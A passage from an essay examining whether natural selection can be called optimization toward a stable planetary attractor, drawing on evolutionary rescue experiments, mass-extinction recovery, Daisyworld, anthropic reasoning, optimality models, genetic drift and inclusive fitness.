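Pagel and colleagues also calculated a critical rate of about 0.022 from theory. Their printed formula omits the factor of 2 that appears under the square root in the derivation above. If their calculation omitted it too, the corrected rate would be about 0.031, which is still within their range.

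If the environment drifts slowly enough for species to survive, a target that counts only species can still be met, but heritable types keep changing for as long as the drift lasts. At 0.03 standard deviations a generation, a trait's average moves by one standard deviation in about 33 generations.

Some populations also withstand a change of climate without evolving. Organisms with the same genes can develop differently in different conditions, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity, and this can reduce how much selection has to change the population. Reduced competition can also keep numbers stable. Chevin and Bridle describe great tits in the Netherlands that laid their eggs at the wrong time and raised fewer young as a result. The population did not decline, because the surviving young faced less competition and more of them went on to breed. Stability of that kind would remain if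 heritable differences were removed, so it cannot be attributed to selection.

### Evolutionary rescue

In evolutionary rescue, a population heading for extinction recovers because it evolves by natural selection. Its size follows a U-shaped curve, falling while most individuals cannot cope and rising once those that can cope have multiplied.

Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, exposed bacteria to doses of streptomycin that kill nearly all cells. In one experiment, 3 of 47 small populations survived, as did 25 of 48 large ones, which had 7.5 times the volume. If each portion the size of a small population had the same independent chance of containing a cell that could save the population, about 39% of the large populations should have survived. In fact 52% did, which is a reasonable match given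 that the estimate is based on only three surviving small populations.

Their other experiment varied genetic diversity and kept population size the same. Between 60% and 80% of the diverse populations recovered, depending on the dose, compared with 40% of those that each started from a single clone. Some single-clone populations recovered because they could still mutate. Nearly all the surviving populations were resistant at the end, and nearly all the extinct ones were still sensitive when last sampled. Heritable differences therefore caused the recovery, but the bacteria did not return to their old state, because their type had changed and the rescued populations were still smaller than untreated ones after 53 hours.

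The speed of the change can determine which evolutionary routes are open. Haley Lindsey and colleagues raised the dose of another antibiotic, rifampicin, for 1,255 populations of *E. coli*. All the populations ended at the same dose, but they reached it immediately, halfway through or only at the end (Macmillan's *Apply What You’ve Learned*). Populations were more likely to die out when the change was sudden. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) explains one reason. Some mutations helped only at low doses, but they made a second, stronger mutation useful. Bacteria that went straight to the highest dose could not take this two-step path.

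Very strong selection can also block such paths. In *Efficient Search and Responsiveness Trade-offs in a Markov Chain Model of Evolution*, Menezes and Kabamba model a population of one individual that produces one offspring, and only one of the two survives. The offspring wins with probability *F*<sub>o</sub><sup>*N*</sup>/(*F*<sub>o</sub><sup>*N*</sup> + *F*<sub>p</sub><sup>*N*</sup>), where *F*<sub>o</sub> and *F*<sub>p</sub> are the fitnesses of offspring and parent and *N* is the strictness of selection. Suppose the environment has changed and the population must pass through a type with 80% of the parent's fitness to reach the new best type. An offspring of this intermediate type wins 44% of the time when *N* is 1, 10% of the time when *N* is 10, and about once in 70,000 contests when *N* is 50. Strict selection keeps the population near a good type in a constant environment, but can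 also keep the population there after a better type has become available.

Larger organisms have smaller populations and fewer chances of a lucky mutation. In *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*, researchers moved flour beetles to a poor diet of mostly corn flour for six generations. Some populations had earlier passed through a bottleneck, a period of very low numbers that removes genetic variation. Chevin and Bridle report that these populations were more likely to go extinct and adapted more slowly if they survived.

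Proof from the wild that evolution can rescue a population is scarce, because researchers can't control the weather and a population may recover simply because the stress has ended. The best case so far is the scarlet monkeyflower, a plant of stream banks in California and Oregon. UBC News' *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026) describes how Daniel Anstett, Amy Angert and colleagues followed its populations through the drought of 2012 to 2015 and sequenced plants from 55 of them. Prisco's *A wildflower in California reveals a newly documented evolutionary process* (2026) reports that numbers fell by up to 90% in some places and took two or three years to rebound. The populations that had changed most at genetic sites linked to climate recovered fastest. This is a correlation across populations, and only three of them did particularly well. Infobae's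 *Así una flor silvestre enfrentó a la megasequía de California* (2026) adds that three others died out.

UC Davis' *A Native California Wildflower Isn’t Keeping Up with Climate Change* (2026) reports that mountain populations of another Californian plant, the mountain jewelflower, are struggling to survive both summers and winters. Selection therefore widens the range of changes that a population can survive, but a population that adapts too slowly leaves the proposed target unless other species take its place.

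### What came back after the mass extinctions

The fossil record shows that environments can change too fast for many species to adapt. The largest mass extinction, 252 million years ago at the end of the Permian, followed enormous volcanic eruptions in Siberia. David Raup (1979) estimated that it may have wiped out as many as 96% of marine species. Steven Stanley (2016), in *Estimates of the magnitudes of major marine mass extinctions in earth history*, lowered the figure to about 81%, partly by subtracting the extinctions that would have happened anyway. The asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, killed off about three quarters of all species.

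How long life takes to recover depends on what one counts. In *Rapid recovery of life at ground zero of the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, Christopher Lowery and colleagues (2018) found traces of life even in the crater that the asteroid left in Mexico, dating to within years of the impact, and a productive community within 30,000 years. The number of species took far longer to recover. In *Delayed biological recovery from extinctions throughout the fossil record*, James Kirchner and Anne Weil (2000) found that new groups appeared fastest about 10 million years after a peak in extinction.

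A fossil record of nannoplankton, tiny floating algae with chalky plates, comes closest to a direct test of the proposal. *Diversity decoupled from ecosystem function and resilience during mass extinction recovery* (Alvarez et al., 2019) tracks these algae over the 13 million years after the asteroid impact. For the first 1.8 million years, one species after another bloomed and faded. The community then became much steadier and stayed so, long before the number of species had recovered. This stable state was a new one, with different species from those before the impact.

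Recovery after the Permian extinction was slower and less even. Zhong-Qiang Chen and Michael Benton (2012), in *The timing and pattern of biotic recovery following the end-Permian mass extinction*, concluded that a stable, complex ecosystem took 8 to 9 million years to re-emerge. Further warming and loss of oxygen in the sea repeatedly interrupted the recovery, so the disturbance was a series of shocks on top of a lasting change. Some places recovered sooner. Xu Dai and colleagues (2023) described fossils from southern China that include predatory fish, lobsters and other members of a complex food web from only about a million years after the extinction.

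The species that disappeared never returned, though others took over many of their roles. The corals that had built Permian reefs died out, and a different group of corals began to build reefs in the Middle Triassic. But William Foster and Richard Twitchett's *Functional diversity of marine ecosystems after the Late Permian mass extinction event* (2014) found that nearly every way of life on the sea floor had at least one surviving group, although some groups had very few species left.

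The asteroid impact left the role of large land animal vacant. In *The Evolution of Maximum Body Size of Terrestrial Mammals*, Felisa Smith and colleagues (2010) found that the largest mammals weighed around 10 kilograms before the impact and eventually reached as much as 17 tonnes. Maximum size levelled off about 40 million years ago, at a similar limit on different continents and in unrelated groups. An observer could not have predicted which mammals would become giants, but a rule about maximum size would have held repeatedly. Yudkowsky thought the word "optimization" was most useful for this kind of regularity.

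Two of the four definitions of stability, steady numbers and permanence, fail because they require the same species to persist. A steady species count works better if the modeller allows about 10 million years for recovery and accepts a new level afterwards. Local mammal communities, for example, had more species after they recovered from the asteroid than before it. The fourth definition, uninvadability, is almost impossible to check in fossils. Defining stability as a constant set of roles that different species can fill over time works best, but the original proposal does not include this definition.

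Selection explains more here than it did with wolves and hares. Without heritable differences within species, the population sizes of the asteroid's survivors might still have stabilized, but small mammals would not have evolved into elephants.

### Daisyworld

The planet imposes conditions on living things, but they also change the planet. In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that organisms keep the planet habitable. Critics objected that natural selection favours organisms that reproduce well, whatever that does to the planet. Andrew Watson and Lovelock (1983) replied with a model in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*.

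Their imaginary planet, Daisyworld, has black and white daisies and a sun that slowly brightens. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C. Black daisies absorb more sunlight, which warms them and the planet, and white ones reflect more, which cools both. The area covered by each kind, *a*, changes at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *a*(*xβ* − 0.3)

where *x* is the share of bare ground, 0.3 is the death rate and *β* is the growth rate at the local temperature *T*. The growth rate is 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)², or zero where this is negative.

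The model steadies the temperature by changing the proportions of black and white daisies. In its simplest version, black daisies are always 10 °C warmer than white ones. The two kinds can coexist at stable numbers only if they grow equally fast, so their temperatures must be equally far from 22.5 °C. Black daisies therefore stay at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is.

With Watson and Lovelock's values, both kinds of daisy persist while sunlight rises from 74% to 136% of a reference level. Over that range the planet cools slightly, from about 26 °C to 19 °C, whereas without daisies it would warm from about 5 °C to 51 °C.

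Climate regulation in Daisyworld depends on heritable differences in colour between daisies. If every daisy were grey and reflected as much light as bare soil, the temperature would follow the sun's output, and daisies could persist only while that output was between 77% and 114% of its reference level. Selection between colours steadies the climate and widens the range of solar output in which daisies can persist.

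In the model, after the black daisies have gone, white ones keep the planet cool until sunlight reaches about 156%. Then they die out and the temperature jumps above 60 °C. White seeds could not grow again until sunlight fell below about 122%. Between those two levels, the planet is stable either with or without daisies, so if a disturbance killed nearly all of them, the damage would be permanent, even though the planet had looked steady before.

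The main weakness is that Watson and Lovelock chose daisies whose effect on themselves matches their effect on the planet. They also fixed the best temperature for growth. David Robertson and Joseph Robinson (1998), in *Darwinian Daisyworld*, let the daisies adapt to whatever temperature they experienced, and the regulation broke down, because daisies that tolerate heat no longer need to be white. Timothy Lenton and Lovelock (2000) answered in *Daisyworld is Darwinian* that real organisms can adapt only within limits, and that regulation returns when the model includes them.

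Life on Earth has sometimes made its own conditions worse. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthesizing bacteria began to build up in the air. It was poisonous to many organisms and may have helped cause a severe ice age by destroying methane, a gas that had kept the planet warm. Natural selection does not prevent the by-products of successful growth from having such effects.

### Selection by survival alone

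W. Ford Doolittle was an early critic of Gaia, arguing that planets do not reproduce and so cannot evolve by natural selection. He later answered his own objection in *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia* (2014), arguing that differences in persistence can partly substitute for differences in reproduction.

Suppose life begins on 100,000 planets. On 1,000 of them it happens to stabilize the climate, and the risk of extinction is 5% in each 100 million years. On the rest, the risk is 50%. After a billion years, about 599 of the stabilized planets and 97 of the others still have life. Without any planet reproducing, the stabilized ones have risen from 1% to 86% of the planets with life.

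This is sorting, which does not by itself make any planet steadier than it was at the start. Doolittle adds that whatever lasts longer has more time to acquire further features that help it last. Even so, the 86% figure excludes the planets that were lost, which are more than 99% of those in the example.

*Selection for Gaia across Multiple Scales* (Lenton et al., 2018) discusses a mechanism that can operate on one planet, which it calls sequential selection. Life may repeatedly destabilize its environment and collapse, with the survivors starting again with a different set of organisms and chemical cycles. Each new arrangement soon ends unless it is stable. If each has a 10% chance of being stable, and each collapse has a 10% chance of killing everything, the probability that life eventually reaches a stable arrangement is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%.

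Sequential selection fits the proposal better than Daisyworld does, because it describes a search that stops when it reaches something stable. It also suggests that disturbances can help that search. In *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger*, Rudy Arthur, Arwen Nicholson and Nathan Mayne (2024) subjected simulated communities of evolving species to periods of severe stress. Some communities died out. The survivors tended to reach larger and more stable states than communities that had never been stressed, because the collapse allowed combinations of species that the old community had kept out. This result is encouraging for the proposal but, like Doolittle's, it applies only to the survivors.

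### Luck, and the evidence of our own existence

Earth has had life for nearly four billion years, while the sun has brightened by roughly 30%. Life's survival could be due to a wide basin of attraction or to luck. Toby Tyrrell (2020) compared these explanations in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*. He generated 100,000 imaginary planets with random climate feedbacks, some of which corrected temperature changes while others amplified them. He simulated each planet 100 times over 3 billion years, with different random shocks in each run.

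In Tyrrell's simulation, about 9% of the planets stayed habitable in at least one of their 100 runs, and only one did so in all 100. Most of those that ever succeeded failed in the large majority of their runs, whereas feedbacks alone would have given each planet the same result every time. A planet that stayed habitable had therefore usually been lucky. Feedbacks still changed the odds, since all planets would have succeeded about equally often if only luck mattered. The feedbacks were assigned at random and did not evolve, so the simulation does not show what selection could add.

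Earth's long record of life is weak evidence about the yearly risk of extinction, and it does little to show whether the planet is robust or was lucky. Suppose half of all living planets keep life for four billion years under a "wide basin" hypothesis, and only 1% do under a "narrow basin" hypothesis. If someone picked a young living planet at random and found it still alive four billion years later, that would favour the wide basin by 50 to 1. But if intelligent life takes about four billion years to evolve, people could only have found themselves on a planet where life had lasted that long, so Earth's survival alone favours neither hypothesis.

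Philosophers disagree about the last step. Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The wide basin would produce 50 times as many inhabited planets of this age, so the assumption restores the ratio of 50 to 1. It also favours almost any hypothesis that fills the universe with observers, which many philosophers consider a reason to reject the assumption.

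The record of past disasters has a similar bias. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) point out that humans could not find traces of a recent catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. Counting past catastrophes can therefore make the worst kinds look rarer than they are. Milder events, which would not have stopped humans from evolving, are more reliable evidence, and so is how quickly communities recovered from them.

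Researchers can also look for the feedbacks directly. The best-known one doesn't require life. Rain reacts with rock and removes carbon dioxide from the air, faster when the climate is warm, which cools the planet. In *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, Constantin Arnscheidt and Daniel Rothman (2022) searched for the effect of such feedbacks in temperature records for the past 66 million years. Over periods of 4,000 to 400,000 years, temperatures drifted less than they would have without stabilizing feedbacks. Over longer periods, the researchers found no sign of this stabilization, and they suggest that chance may have helped to keep Earth habitable.

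## Objections to calling evolution optimization, and the replies

Even if life on a planet does settle into a stable target, whether through selection, climate feedbacks or luck, many biologists and philosophers would object to calling this optimization. Most of their objections come from older arguments about how well selection shapes organisms, but they also bear on the proposal about planets.

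### The connotation of "best"

In ordinary English, to optimize something is to make it as good as it can be. The colleague rejected this sense for her proposal. Her worry about human races and animals has a historical basis. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin adopted it in 1869. Later writers took "fittest" as praise and used it to rank human groups. The eugenics movement, which Francis Galton named in 1883, relied on similar rankings to argue about who should have children.

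The theory does not support such rankings, because a type has a fitness only in a particular environment. One copy of the sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene protects people against severe malaria, and the variant is common where malaria has long been widespread. Where there is no malaria, one copy no longer has this benefit, but two copies still cause a serious disease. The theory also gives no reason to rank humans above other animals, because every living species comes from an equally long line of ancestors that managed to reproduce.

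Someone who wants to keep the word "optimization" can answer that "best" has a neutral meaning in mathematics. Finding the lowest value of a function doesn't imply that low values are good. This answer works if someone has stated the function beforehand, as in the models where each type has a fixed fitness. The proposal about planets has no such function, and in general selection does not maximize a single function of organisms' traits.

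One could instead define the function by the outcome. Kuzenkov and Morozov (2019), in *Towards the Construction of a Mathematically Rigorous Framework*, rank strategy A above strategy B if the amount of B divided by the amount of A eventually falls to zero. They call any function that preserves this ranking "evolutionary fitness". Selection then maximizes fitness in every model where such a function exists, because whatever disappears ranks lower by definition.

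A function that ranks competing types by which will win does not always exist. In one example, each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single function can rank them. When a modeller can derive the function from the equations, it is useful because it predicts the winner. But an observer who ranks the types by waiting to see which survive has not shown that the survivors are best in any sense beyond having survived.

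If "optimizing" doesn't mean "making best", it is unclear what the word adds to "attractor". *The ground of optimization* treats target sets as attractors, so formally the word adds nothing. But the essay also describes ways optimizing systems differ by degree. Robustness is the variety and size of disturbances a system can absorb. A ball in a valley stops at a barrier, but a robot programmed to bring the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball uphill, whereas no change that small would send an ordinary ball to a different place.

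Selection is retargetable in a looser sense. David Reznick, Heather Bryga and John Endler (1990) reported on guppies in Trinidad that researchers had moved from a site where predators ate mainly large adults to one where the main predator ate small young. Within 11 years, or 30 to 60 generations, the guppies had evolved to mature later and at a larger size. A change of predator is not microscopic. A pair of rats landing on an island comes closer to a microscopic change, since two animals weighing a few hundred grams can change which traits selection favours in all the island's ground-nesting birds.

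These comparisons give the word some use, but they require measurements of robustness and retargetability that nobody has made for a planet. Until someone makes them, "attractor" expresses the colleague's claim just as well without suggesting praise.

### History, development and constraint

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known attack on the idea that selection optimizes in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). They complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits and made up a story about how each was useful. If a trait turned out not to be optimal, biologists explained it as a compromise with some other useful trait, so even imperfection counted as a product of adaptation. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to treat organisms as wholes whose ancestry, development and general architecture limit how they can change.

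Spandrels, the tapering spaces where rounded arches meet under a dome, are a by-product of putting a dome on arches. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. Similarly, a trait may be useful now without having evolved for that use, or may have no use at all.

The nerve to a giraffe's voice box shows how ancestry can limit design. It runs from the head down the neck, loops around a large artery near the heart and climbs back up, which makes it several metres longer than a direct connection would be. In fish, the corresponding nerve passes behind a gill artery on a fairly direct route. As the heart and the head moved apart in later animals, the loop grew longer, and presumably no possible mutation could have rerouted the nerve without causing harm.

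Selection can also produce different results from similar pressures. Lewontin pointed out in *Adaptation* (1978) that the Indian rhinoceros has one horn and African rhinoceroses have two. Horns may well be useful for defence in both places, but that is no reason to think one horn works better in India and two in Africa.

These examples refute the claim that selection produces the best conceivable organism, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that it leads to an attractor. A ball that stops in a hollow halfway down a bumpy slope is still in the target set, and the colleague expected life to have many such hollows. Such constraints help determine how many hollows there are and which ones a population can reach.

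A stronger version of the objection is that a trait may stay the same because no alternatives arise. Development would then explain its stability, and the trait would fail the test of whether selection is responsible. The seven neck vertebrae of nearly all mammals, from mice to giraffes, could be an example, but embryos with other numbers do occur. Frietson Galis (1999) argued that the mutations responsible also tend to cause cancers and other defects, so selection removes most carriers. If she is right, development limits the options and selection keeps the number at seven, so both are parts of the same explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on adaptationism, the view that selection explains most traits, discusses whether constraints are rivals to adaptive explanations.

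### What an optimality model tests

John Maynard Smith answered the charge of storytelling in a 1978 review, *Optimization Theory in Evolution*. He explained that an optimality model makes assumptions about which traits are possible, what selection maximizes and how offspring inherit the trait. Biologists use the model to test these assumptions, not to test whether nature optimizes. If the prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

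Geoffrey Parker's work on yellow dung flies is a standard example. Males wait at fresh cowpats for females. A male that copulates for longer fertilizes more of the female's eggs, because his sperm displace more of the sperm from earlier males, but each extra minute gains him less than the one before. Guarding the female while she lays her eggs and then finding another takes him about 156 minutes. Parker assumed that selection maximizes the number of eggs a male fertilizes per minute, and so predicted that copulation should last 41 minutes. He observed an average of about 36.

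A simplified curve shows how the prediction works. Suppose that a male fertilizes a share 1 − e<sup>−0.0635*t*</sup> of the eggs after *t* minutes, with the number 0.0635 chosen to put the best time at 41 minutes. Dividing this share by 156 + *t* gives his rate of success:

| Minutes of copulation | Share of eggs fertilized | Clutches' worth of eggs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 0.245 |
| 36 | 90% | 0.281 |
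| 41 | 93% | 0.282 |
| 80 | 99% | 0.253 |

On this curve, a male that stops at 36 minutes loses only 0.5% of the maximum rate. The observation therefore fits the model well, but the exact position of the peak makes little difference to the male's rate. The model is more informative about the times it rules out, since a male loses 13% by stopping at 20 minutes and 10% by continuing to 80.

A failed prediction can show what an optimization model left out. David Lack proposed in the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs that leaves the most surviving young. In a study of great tits near Oxford, Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins (1987) found an average clutch of about 8.5 eggs, although clutches of 12 produced the most survivors. They attributed much of the difference to bad years, which reduce survival most in large broods.

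This matters because growth compounds from year to year. Suppose large clutches leave 1.6 descendants per parent in a good year and 0.6 in a bad one, while small clutches leave 1.2 and 0.9. Large clutches have the higher average, 1.10 against 1.05. But after one good year and one bad year, the large-clutch type has shrunk to 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 of its original numbers, while the small-clutch type has grown to 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. The gap of three or four eggs showed that Lack's model was wrong about what selection maximizes.

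Critics of this way of working object that if a biologist can keep adding factors such as bad years, tired parents or hungry predators until the prediction fits, no observation will ever count against optimality. *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (Pierce and Ollason, 1987) makes several independent criticisms of this kind, including that animals should not be expected to be optimal. Gardner replies that critics mistake a research method for a hypothesis. He agrees that organisms are plainly not perfectly optimal, but thinks that a large gap between prediction and observation usually leads biologists to something they had overlooked.

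His reply is convincing only if each repair makes a testable prediction beyond the case it was made for. The explanation of the great tits does, because it implies that birds in places with steadier conditions should lay closer to their most productive number of eggs. The critics' complaint is justified for repairs that make no such prediction.

In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008), the philosopher Angela Potochnik separates optimality models from adaptationism and argues that they will remain useful whether or not adaptationism survives. But if the models do not test whether selection finds the best available trait, their success is not direct evidence that it does. The dung fly case shows that selection probably came close for one trait in one species, but it does not establish that evolution optimizes in general.

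### Chance

Genetic drift is a change in how common gene variants are, caused by luck in which organisms survive, which reproduce and which gene copies they pass on. It can remove a useful variant and spread a harmful one. In the valley analogy, drift is like random shaking that sometimes moves the ball uphill.

Motoo Kimura worked out how often a new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population. Consider organisms with two copies of each gene in a population of *N*, where *N* counts individuals that contribute equally to reproduction on average. If one copy of the mutation changes fitness by a fraction *s*, and two copies by twice as much, the probability is approximately

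(1 − e<sup>−2*s*</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−4*Ns*</sup>)

With no effect on fitness, the probability is 1/(2*N*), because each of the 2*N* gene copies has the same chance of being the ancestor of all later ones. The table compares such a neutral mutation with one that raises or lowers fitness by 0.1%:

| Population | Neutral | 0.1% advantage | 0.1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0061 | 0.0041 |
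| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.00004 |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.0020 | Practically zero |

In a population of 100, the helpful mutation spreads only slightly more often than the neutral one, and the harmful one spreads about 80% as often as the neutral one. In a population of 100,000, the helpful mutation spreads about 400 times as often as the neutral one. It still disappears in about 998 cases out of 1,000, mostly in the first few generations, when only a few individuals carry it. Selection in a large population therefore depends on the same useful mutation occurring many times, or on many different useful mutations.

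Kimura's 1968 neutral theory holds that most of the DNA and protein changes that accumulate as species evolve are neutral and spread by drift. A population of *N* individuals produces 2*Nu* new neutral mutations per generation, where *u* is the rate per gene copy, and each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of spreading to the whole population. Multiplying the two gives *u*, so neutral changes accumulate indefinitely, at the same rate in large and small populations.

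The neutral theory refutes the view that every difference between species is an improvement, or even an adaptation. It does not attribute eyes and wings to drift, and Kimura accepted that selection shapes such traits. Under the theory, selection also removes harmful mutations, which explains why the most important parts of a protein usually change slowest. Neither the neutral theory nor its successor, the nearly neutral theory, excludes adaptation. Van Cleve describes how the two theories led biologists in the 1970s to argue about how much of evolution selection explains.

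If a "type" is an exact DNA sequence, neutral mutations are a problem for the proposal, because no planet with mutation would have stable types. The rule of keeping only variables that affect the later kinds or numbers of living things avoids this. A neutral mutation normally affects neither, so two organisms that differ only by neutral mutations count as the same type.

Drift also limits how close a population can get to a peak. Once the remaining improvements would raise fitness by much less than about 1/(4*N), they behave almost like neutral changes. Michael Lynch and colleagues have proposed that this limit, which they call the drift barrier, explains why bacteria such as *E. coli* copy their DNA more accurately than humans do. Bacterial populations are far larger, so selection can favour smaller improvements in accuracy. In Flint's terms, drift makes the target an area around the peak,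 and the area is wider for smaller populations. A population that tends to stay within such an area still meets his definition. In a population so small that selection has almost no influence, the area includes nearly every state the population could reach, so there is no longer a tendency towards a smaller target.

### Purpose and the maximizing organism

A heart seems to be for pumping blood, and biologists often write about animals as if they had goals. Neither the heart nor natural selection has intentions, but some theorists think this way of speaking has an exact mathematical justification. They claim that selection makes organisms appear designed to maximize something.

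Gardner argues that this something is inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction, minus the effects of others' behaviour on it, plus the effects of the individual's behaviour on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene variant than random members of the population. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sibling can raise three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so the animal's inclusive fitness rises by ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Selection can favour such help even though the helper has fewer offspring of its own.

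Gardner does not claim that organisms reach the maximum. He thinks an imperfect organism can still show its purpose, just as a broken watch is still recognizably a device for telling the time. He bases this view on Fisher's theorem in its narrow sense, which he thinks identifies what adaptations are for.

Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to connect this way of thinking with population genetics. He compares an evolving population with an imaginary decision-maker who chooses the best strategy from an available set, and proves links between the two. Roughly, they are:

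- If every individual has the best available strategy, selection does not change gene frequencies, and no available alternative could spread.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection does not change gene frequencies, but a better alternative could spread.
- If individuals differ in success, selection changes the frequency of each gene variant by its covariance with relative success.
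- If selection does not change gene frequencies and no available alternative could spread, every individual has the best available strategy.

Grafen's links describe what holds if a population is in a certain state, but they do not imply that a population will reach that state. In the earlier example where individuals carrying two different variants of a gene were fittest, the population stopped changing with more than half of all newborns below the best fitness. This does not contradict Grafen, because a variant that gave every carrier the best fitness could still spread. But we cannot tell from his links whether such a variant will ever arise.

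Samir Okasha and Cedric Paternotte (2014) put this criticism differently. They pointed out that the links hold even when strong genetic or developmental constraints keep organisms far from the best strategy. The links therefore cannot justify assuming that selection will produce well-adapted behaviour. They thought Grafen's results were more useful as a set of axioms for what "fitness" should mean.

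Birch (2015) concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant principle of maximization. He separates claims about where populations come to rest from claims about the direction in which they change, and claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about what its individuals do. A result about direction, such as Fisher's, does not imply one about resting points. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then showing that those conditions held while a particular trait evolved.

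Van Cleve reviews one such result, which some biologists call the streetcar theory. A population settles at one genetic equilibrium after another, like a streetcar making stops, and at each one a new mutation may move it further. In the models he describes, an equilibrium that no new mutation can disturb produces an evolutionarily stable strategy, as a simple game would predict. Genetic details can delay a population without changing where it ends up. The result requires mutations to be rare enough for the population to settle between them, and the necessary mutations have to occur eventually. Even then, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, the final equilibrium need not have the highest mean fitness.

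Later work has made Grafen's mathematics more general without closing the gap. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* (Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen, 2017) covers finite populations with changing environments and a changing mix of ages or other classes. It defines fitness by comparing each individual with the norm for its class, using reproductive value, the share of a distant future gene pool that will descend from an individual. If the normal value for a ten-year-old is 2, and a particular ten-year-old has surviving prospects and a share in its offspring together worth 2.4, its fitness is (2.4 − 2)/2, or 0.2.

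With this definition, the average effect of selection takes a very simple form even when the environment fluctuates. But the team acknowledge that they could not establish definite links to the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies. They also say their model lacks dynamic sufficiency, which means it does not contain enough genetic detail to calculate each generation from the last, and so cannot show that a population settles.

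A related dispute is whether inclusive fitness is well defined for an individual. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees with critics that Hamilton's definition requires the effects of different individuals to add up. Alarm calls break this rule because an animal that calls reveals its position to predators, so it may benefit less when a neighbour calls too. The value of the neighbour's call then depends on what both animals do, and one cannot credit it to the neighbour alone.

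The usual defence is that selection acts on small differences. If most animals call on 30% of occasions and a mutant calls on 31%, the direct effects are proportional to 0.01. The troublesome effect requires both animals to differ from the majority, so it is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is small enough for the modeller to ignore.

Whether adaptations evolve in such small steps is an open question. Fisher argued that they must, because a large random change to a complicated organism is likely to do harm. By his formula, a mutation one fifth as large as the remaining distance to the optimum has a 31% chance of being an improvement if it affects 25 traits, a 16% chance if it affects 100, and a 2% chance if it affects 400. Kimura replied that drift removes most mutations with tiny effects. H. Allen Orr later combined the two arguments and showed that adaptation should begin with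 fairly large steps and continue with smaller ones. The approximation behind inclusive fitness is therefore most reliable when a population is near a peak.

Birch concludes that if a complex social adaptation evolves through small improvements, inclusive fitness provides a constant standard for what counts as an improvement, even when selection favours helping oneself at one stage and helping relatives at another. But how often populations make such improvements is an empirical question, and he doubts that selection generally brings organisms close to the best they could be.

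Laurent Lehmann, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2015) reached a similar result in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, finding no simple goal that individuals in an uninvadable population always appear to pursue. When selection is weak, though, individuals behave as if they valued a mixture of their own and others' payoffs. In 2019, Samuel Levin and Grafen defended inclusive fitness as an indispensable approximation for understanding how organisms are designed. The two sides now largely agree that the approximation is inexact and disagree mainly about how good it is.

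The colleague's proposal does not depend on this dispute. However, its defenders cannot use the apparent design of organisms as evidence that life settles into a stable state, because better hunting can make a predator's population less stable.

### Whether evolution optimized for intelligence

The fact that evolution produced humans does not show that it optimized for intelligence, though people sometimes say it does. One lineage can become intelligent even if evolution has no general tendency to produce intelligence.

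To make this point, the colleague wrote jokingly that if humans destroyed themselves and some other intelligent animals survived, we would have to say that natural selection had optimized for less-than-human intelligence. Anyone who infers the target from the present state of the world has to revise that target whenever the world changes.

A long rise in intelligence would not be enough to show a tendency either. In a simple model, a million lineages start with the simplest possible nervous system. At each of 100 steps, a lineage becomes one unit more or less complex with equal probability, except at the minimum, where it can only go up. Half the lineages end up no more than about 7 units above the minimum, but the most complex one reaches nearly 50, with about three quarters of its steps upward. If its members could study their ancestry, they would see a fairly steady climb, although nothing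 in the process favoured complexity. Gould made a similar argument in *Full House* (1996) and pointed out that most living things are still bacteria.

To show that selection tends towards intelligence, one would need to find that many lineages with different starting points became more intelligent, and did so more often than chance would predict. Some evidence supports such a tendency. Apes, dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses all solve difficult problems, and several of these groups evolved their large brains independently. Ways of life such as living in complex groups or finding hidden food may therefore favour intelligence repeatedly.

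However, the tendency is far from general. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024), Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and Robert Barton looked for a trend towards larger brains relative to body size across the mammals. They found one in only three orders, and it was by far the strongest in primates. If selection generally led to bigger brains in mammals, the other orders should show the trend too.

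Brains need a lot of energy, which helps to explain the difference. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and brain size differed clearly within two generations. Females with larger brains did better on a test of telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. Selection therefore favours a bigger brain only when the benefits of extra intelligence outweigh such drawbacks, and for many animals they evidently do not.

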